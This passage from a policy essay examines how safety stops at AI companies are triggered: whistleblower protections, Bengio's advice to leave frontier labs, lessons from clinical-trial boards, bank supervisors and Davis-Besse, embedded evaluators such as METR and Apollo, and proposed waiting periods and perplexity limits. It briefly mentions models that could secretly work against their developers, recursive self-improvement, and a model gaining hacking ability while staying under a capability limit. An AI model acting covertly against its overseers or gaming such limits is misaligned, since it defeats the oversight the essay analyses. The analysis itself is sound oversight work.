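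Dismissals can make colleagues afraid to speak whether or not they were justified. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that the three researchers wrote on October 8 to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and another advisory body, saying that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. A modest increase in fear can make silence much more likely. In the earlier volunteer's dilemma, with ten witnesses and a call that succeeds half the time, the chance that nobody calls rises from 36 to 78 percent if each witness expects to lose twice as much by calling. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three, it could reduce that fear by letting an independent person examine the evidence and publish a conclusion.

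### Whether to stay or leave

Five days after Robinson's essay appeared, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, published *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026). He conceded that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he argued that the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough, partly because it conflicts with their main goal of shipping the next model. He also admitted that he had once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing the work he loved, and asked readers to reflect honestly on whether they wanted to be part of an effort that may endanger humanity.

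Bengio has a stake in his advice. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is building AI it hopes will be safe by design, and he told readers that it needs people like them. His argument could still be right, and LawZero does offer them a way to keep working on safety.

The main objection is that the people most likely to take his advice are also the most likely to call a trigger. Suppose ten evaluators at a company all see a dangerous result. Two of them each have a 60 percent chance of calling for a stop, and the other eight each have a 5 percent chance. The chance that at least one does is about 89 percent. If the two resign and the company replaces them with people like the other eight, that chance falls to 40 percent.

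The value of staying also depends on how often the company's leaders act on calls to stop. If they act on half, the two resignations in this invented example cut the chance of a stop from about 45 to 20 percent. If they act on only a tenth, the chance falls from about 9 to 4 percent, and the two who resigned might well achieve more elsewhere. Much of the disagreement between Bengio and those who stay is therefore about whether leaders listen. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that they sometimes do, while the reported reply to the two employees who asked for better monitoring suggests the opposite.

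Staying at the company is useful only if the person would speak up. Bengio quotes Coxon's description of an "atmosphere of almost resignation" at work, in which people keep their heads down and try to make their own part as safe as they can. Such employees do little to make it more likely that someone will invoke a commitment. They may also make the company look safer than it is, because outsiders see a large safety team and assume that someone on it would object.

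Resignations can also put pressure on a company, but the effect depends on who leaves. OpenAI's staff defeated the board in 2023 because nearly everyone threatened to leave together, including the people who built and ran the models. A few departing safety researchers cannot stop a training run, and the company may find it easier to proceed without them. If the engineers who train the models left for LawZero, they would slow the work directly. A threat to resign is often more useful than a resignation because an employee can repeat it.

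An employee who is unsure whether to leave could decide in advance what would make her resign. For example, she might resolve to resign and tell the board why if leaders overrule a documented call and give no written reason within two weeks. This resembles the if-then plans that help people act on intentions they still hold. It would also protect her from the gradual rationalisation that Bengio recognised in himself, because if she stayed, she would have to admit to herself that she was breaking her own rule.

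### Whether the law protects a caller

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but releasing a model that has crossed a company's own threshold may not break any law. The table compares three sets of rules that more closely fit the situation of someone who invokes an if-then commitment.

| | California's SB 53 | Proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | European Union |
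|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Still a bill in August 2026 | Has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 |
| Who is protected | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | AI employees, and contractors in a later version | Employees, contractors, former staff and some others |
| What they may report | A catastrophic danger or a breach of the state's frontier AI law | A substantial and specific danger or a breach of federal law | A breach of EU law |
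| Breach of a voluntary policy | Protected if the law requires the company to follow that policy | Protected if the breach creates such a danger | Protected if the breach may also violate EU law |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and forbids materially misleading statements about their compliance. An evaluator who reasonably believes that her company has broken its framework can therefore report a breach of law without having to show that a catastrophe is likely. Catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, is a separate ground for protection, although Sayidali and colleagues describe it as the only one.

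The protection may not cover every promise a company makes. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. If Anthropic broke a promise that appeared only in the voluntary policy, an employee who reported the breach would need another legal ground for protection, such as a catastrophic danger or a misleading public statement. An employee should therefore check which document contains the promise before reporting a breach.

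SB 53's danger ground also requires more than the doubt that is enough under a rule-out standard. The caller must have reasonable cause to believe that a specific and substantial danger exists. The law would more clearly protect a caller who has only doubts if the published framework explicitly made doubt a trigger for safeguards, because ignoring her would then breach the framework.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress usually passes. Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the strongest of the current proposals because it covers dangers that are not yet illegal. Grassley's bill would also let employees report inside or outside the company and void contracts that force such disputes into private arbitration.

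The bill would protect an employee who reported that her company had missed its own testing deadline only if she reasonably believed that the delay created a substantial and specific danger. It could also protect an employee who reported a reckless decision that complied with company policy. Such complaints may become more common than reports of clear breaches, because Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy replaced several fixed duties with judgment.

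The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, now including the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a voluntary code that gives them one way to show that they comply with the act. Breaking a framework written under the code is not automatically illegal, but it may be good evidence that the company has failed in its duty to reduce risk. An engineer in San Francisco can send information to the EU's AI Office, but European rules may do little to protect her if an American employer dismisses her under an American contract.

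California is trying another way to hold a company to its own policies. In November 2026 it sued OpenAI under laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, as ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reported. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies while assuring the public that it tested models under strict control. No court has ruled on these allegations. If the state wins, employees at other companies would have a stronger argument that a gap between public promises and private conduct is illegal. California's general whistleblower law already protects people who report suspected illegality to the government or to their superiors.

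None of this would clearly have protected the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, even if their account is accurate. SB 53 protects disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities, and people inside the company who have authority over the employee or can investigate the problem. METR and Redwood Research are outside safety groups, so the law would probably not protect the researchers if they were dismissed for what they told either group, even if speaking to it was part of their job. If they could show that a protected internal report contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

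## Triggers held by outsiders: trial monitors, bank supervisors and AI evaluators

An outsider who holds a trigger has no launch to defend, and the company she is judging cannot deny her a promotion. But she knows less about the model than its developers do and may depend on them for access to it. Medicine, banking and nuclear power have all given outsiders a say in when to stop, with very different results.

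### Stopping a heart-drug trial

In many large clinical trials, an independent monitoring board examines the results while the trial is running. The doctors treating the patients don't see which group is doing better. A statistical centre compares the groups for the board, whose members should have no financial interest in the outcome. The board recommends whether to stop the trial and the sponsor decides, but a sponsor that ignored a warning of harm would have to answer to regulators and ethics committees.

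Boards need a stopping rule because repeated looks at the data produce false alarms. Suppose a drug has no effect, and the board will stop if the two groups ever differ by more than 1.96 standard errors (a standard error measures how much chance alone typically moves the result). With one look, the board stops wrongly 5 percent of the time. With five looks, it does so about 14 percent of the time. A common remedy, which O'Brien and Fleming proposed in 1979, demands much stronger evidence early on. For five equally spaced looks, the limit at look *k* is

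*z* = 2.04 × √(5/*k*).

The required difference is then 4.56 standard errors at the first look, 3.23 at the second and 2.04 at the last, which brings the overall risk of a false alarm back to 5 percent. The board adopts these limits before it has any results to debate.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 to test drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. People who have these heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so many doctors expected the drugs to save lives, and some thought it unethical to give patients a placebo. The investigators had planned a statistical test for benefit only, but the monitoring board added a boundary for harm.

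In April 1989, the results for two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, crossed that boundary. The board recommended stopping them, and the government institute that sponsored the trial agreed. By the final count, which Echt and colleagues reported in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The difference was about 4.0 standard errors, enough to cross the O'Brien–Fleming limit at the second of five looks. The trial continued with the third drug, which had not shown the same harm, until 1991, when the sponsor stopped that part early too.

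The board could stop a treatment the investigators believed in because it had a count of deaths that they could not see, not because it understood heart disease better. At first, its members reviewed the results under coded labels, without knowing which group was taking the drugs. An AI evaluator rarely has such clear evidence, because a model release has no placebo group and the harm she fears has usually not happened yet.

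### Closing a bank before its money runs out

A bank supervisor who acts early may destroy a business that would have recovered. In the 1980s, American regulators let many failing savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover, and the eventual losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, a rule that uses thresholds for capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer lose anything.

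Under the version in force during the financial crisis that began in 2007, a bank became "undercapitalized" if its capital fell below 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets. It then had to submit a recovery plan, limit its growth and normally stop paying dividends. If a simpler measure of capital fell to 2 percent of total assets, regulators generally had to close the bank or take control of it within 90 days.

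The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, assessed the rule in 2011. Regulators had used it about ten times as often since the crisis began as before. Yet every bank that came under the rule for lack of capital and then failed cost the deposit insurance fund money. As a share of assets, those losses were about as large as at failed banks that had never come under it. Regulators replied that the rule still encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly. GAO recommended that regulators consider adding triggers that would force them to act earlier.

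Reported capital is a late warning sign because it falls only when a bank records its losses. Suppose a bank has $1 billion of assets and $100 million of capital, or 10 percent. If borrowers will never repay $90 million of its loans but the bank has not yet written them off, its true capital ratio is about 1 percent, while its official ratio is still 10 percent, comfortably above the threshold.

Supervisors often see trouble before it shows up in a bank's capital, but no rule comparable to the capital triggers makes them act on it. Silicon Valley Bank still met the highest capital standard at the end of 2022 and failed the following March. The Federal Reserve later found that its supervisors had 31 open safety warnings at the bank, about three times the average for similar banks. They had not made the bank fix these weaknesses in time.

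### A reactor that ran past its deadline

In August 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warned operators about a newly discovered kind of cracking and wanted the most vulnerable reactors inspected by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, asked to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down but accepted a compromise that let it run until mid-February.

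In March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about six inches deep in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the high-pressure water inside. The plant stayed shut for two years.

The NRC's inspector general concluded that a desire to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the decision. He also found that the commission had informally come to require absolute proof of a safety problem, although its standard was reasonable assurance of safety. Thiokol's managers had reversed the burden of proof in the same way before the Challenger launch, but here the regulator did it. In their defence, the NRC's staff had been worried about cracks, not a hole in the lid, and had judged that a few more weeks of operation would add little risk.

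They also relied on FirstEnergy to tell them what condition the lid was in. In 2006, the company's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution and accepted that employees had misled the commission. The NRC stations inspectors permanently at every nuclear plant, but having them on site did not guarantee that it had independent evidence.

### When outsiders act

An outsider seems more likely to order a stop if she gets an early warning, has her own access to the data, works under a rule that leaves her little discretion, and has no stake in the outcome. The table compares the three cases on these four conditions.

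| | CAST | Prompt corrective action | Davis-Besse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Deaths, counted while the trial ran | Recorded capital, which falls late | Cracks at similar plants, found early |
| Source of data | The trial's statistical centre | Banks' reports, with checks by examiners | Largely the operator |
| Discretion | Some, within agreed boundaries | Wide above the thresholds, little at the lowest | Wide enough to negotiate the date |
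| Stake | None in the drugs | No shares, but a closure may look like failed supervision | Concern about the operator's costs |

The two failures suggest that even a strict rule achieves little if its trigger goes off late, and that an early warning doesn't help much when the regulator can bargain over it. Three cases are too few to show how much each condition matters.

### Laws that enforce a company's own promises

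California requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York will soon do the same. The European Union's AI Act does not require a published framework, but under a voluntary code of practice, developers write one and send it to regulators. In all three places, the developer still writes the thresholds.

California's SB 53 applies most of its duties to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must explain any material change to their safety framework within 30 days of making it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

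New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Developers that sign the EU's code agree to set in advance a limit on the risk they will accept, and not to proceed with a model that exceeds it. They send the framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, and have to publish at most a summary. The AI Act itself is binding, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand access to a model to test it, and ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model that poses a serious systemic risk.

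The American penalties are small compared with what a stop may cost. In the invented example from the first section, a delay cost $500 million, which is 500 times California's maximum fine for a single violation. Companies may not simply pay the fine and carry on, because a lawsuit brings bad publicity and fines for several violations could add up. But a company can weaken a threshold, publish its reasons and remain within the law. State officials also depend heavily on what the developer reports, unless an employee uses the whistleblower protections described in the previous section.

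The EU comes closer to the conditions that CAST met, because its officials can test a model themselves and threaten a larger penalty. They must still decide whether a danger is serious enough to act on, which leaves room for the kind of bargaining that kept Davis-Besse open.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

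Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices that autumn. They have company equipment and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, and it decides what falls within them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should own no shares in the business they examine. The published terms give METR no power to stop a training run or a release.

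METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the company's February risk report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and crude to show much about the overall risk.

A more important disagreement followed in November. Anthropic's trigger for automated research is roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and in August the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version of the report was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. METR's *Review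 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

METR's judgment would have been enough to require safeguards under a strict rule-out standard, but under the published terms it did not oblige Anthropic to do anything. The judgment also appeared on November 5, 113 days after July 15, the date it referred to.

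METR reached that judgment during a wider study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. From August 12 to October 29, METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, Brinsa reports.

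METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable concern, since publishing a method for faster progress would worsen the danger METR was studying, but the redactions also mean that readers have to trust METR about evidence they can't see.

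Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR said that nobody had redacted anything important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted.

### Whether the evaluators are independent

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a RAND programme financed by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. METR has only about 35 employees, most of whom do other work, to monitor a company with thousands.

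The critical reviews of May and November count against the claim that these ties have made METR compliant, but they are a limited test because neither could have stopped an Anthropic launch. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, since a bank cannot expel its government supervisors, while Anthropic invited METR and can end the arrangement.

Accenture, a consulting company and Anthropic's other main evaluator, has a more direct financial interest. It will assess models and test their safeguards, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture will therefore depend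 on the company it judges, as Thiokol depended on NASA.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of the employee-like access Altman promised in September. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but it may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable.

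Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, which is a useful protection. An employee who wants to warn Apollo about a missed threshold would still need to point to a document or test result that Apollo can check.

### The White House accord

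On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement on safety standards. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the agreement describes itself as "morally binding" and calls for four layers of control on the most advanced models, including internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

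Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An auditor who found a breach could embarrass a company, but the accord carries no legal penalty. It has still had some effect, since OpenAI presented its November agreements with evaluators as a way of honouring it. The accord also leaves room for later legislation, so Congress could make the audits legally required.

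### A waiting period that nobody has to call for

Amodei wants such a law. In June, he argued that the government should require tests for the gravest risks and be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November essay went further, according to Parekh's summary in *AI* (2026). It proposed letting government testers or licensed outsiders block internal training as well as releases. It also proposed capability thresholds that would block the training or use of models whose safety and security had not kept pace with their abilities. This would give outsiders the power to stop a company, which no American AI evaluator described so far has.

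One of his proposals is a required wait before a new model may help build its successor. The wait would apply without anyone having to judge whether the model is dangerous. The law would set it at 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic's own wait is 14 days. During Anthropic's wait, its staff may still use the new model for safety and security research. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves with less and less human involvement.

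A fixed wait would meet some of the conditions well. It starts early, before the new model has influenced its successor, and an embedded evaluator could check the company's logs for violations. Nobody has to accuse a colleague's model of anything. The main judgment left is whether a model is capable enough to trigger the wait. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic applies its wait to any model that "advances the frontier". For now, the company itself judges which models do.

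Anthropic's 14-day wait is probably too short for outsiders to learn much. METR's autumn study took eleven weeks, so a review of that length would fit within a 90-day wait but would have barely begun after 14 days. Anthropic also calls its voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments. They put less pressure on the company than a law would, because it can drop them if a rival catches up.

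### A common limit on capability

OpenAI has proposed a different kind of shared trigger. On November 30, Altman and Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, and revise the limits over time. To go past each limit, a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

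Their suggested yardstick, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity. This measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the word that actually comes next at each of *N* points in a text, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that always gave the correct next word a 25 percent chance would have a perplexity of 4, and one that gave it a 50 percent chance would have a perplexity of 2. Lower scores mean better prediction, and models that predict text better have tended to be more capable in general.

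Perplexity is attractive as a trigger because it is a single number that an outsider with access to the model could calculate on texts the company had not seen. Evaluators could also apply it without agreeing on what an entry-level researcher does, which they must do under some existing thresholds.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's own figures four days later and offered to collaborate. But in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit based on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A model could then become much better at breaking into computers and stay under the limit, because it would be no better at predicting text.

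If Kaplan is right, perplexity could look safe while the danger grew, misleading evaluators as recorded capital misled bank regulators. Combining it with direct tests of dangerous abilities would reduce that risk but bring back some of the judgment that using a single number was supposed to avoid. The companies would also have to agree on who decides whether safeguards are adequate. If each company decided for itself, insiders would still be making the decision, even under a shared limit. Amodei noted in September that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need the government's support.

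### The case against outside triggers

Outsiders may not know enough to make the decision. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise suited to the system they are testing, according to EconoTimes. Evaluators who test a model alone may miss what it can do with the right surrounding software, which can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. But a lack of expertise may not be the main obstacle at Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, its Responsible Scaling Officer, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and METR reported that the company's researchers were also very uncertain how to interpret the evidence. The shortage of experts is a more serious problem, since OpenAI and Anthropic already rely on some of the same small group.

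Outsiders can also be slow, but those applying an existing rule can act quickly, as the CAST board did once the deaths crossed its boundary. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree, and the comparison describes legislation well.

The effect of an outsider's delay depends on whether the company may proceed while she deliberates. A company that may proceed until she objects benefits from every week she takes, whereas one that must wait for her agreement has a reason to give her data and staff time promptly. Requiring her agreement is safer when a model is dangerous, but when the model is harmless, it makes patients, businesses and security teams wait for something that would have helped them.

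Capture is the most persistent problem, because an outsider who works with a company for years may come to share its priorities. At Davis-Besse, public officials with legal authority put great weight on an operator's costs. Evaluators who want another contract or invitation have more reason than those officials to accommodate the company. Independent funding and fixed terms would help. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026, how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

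An outsider may also make insiders less willing to speak. As in the volunteer's dilemma, staff could assume that METR will raise the alarm. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone inside a company raises the alarm 60 percent of the time, and that an evaluator working independently would do so 40 percent of the time. If insiders warn as often as before, the chance of at least one warning rises to 76 percent. If they warn only 40 percent of the time, it is 64 percent. If they warn less than a third of the time, the company is less likely to get a warning than it was without the evaluator.
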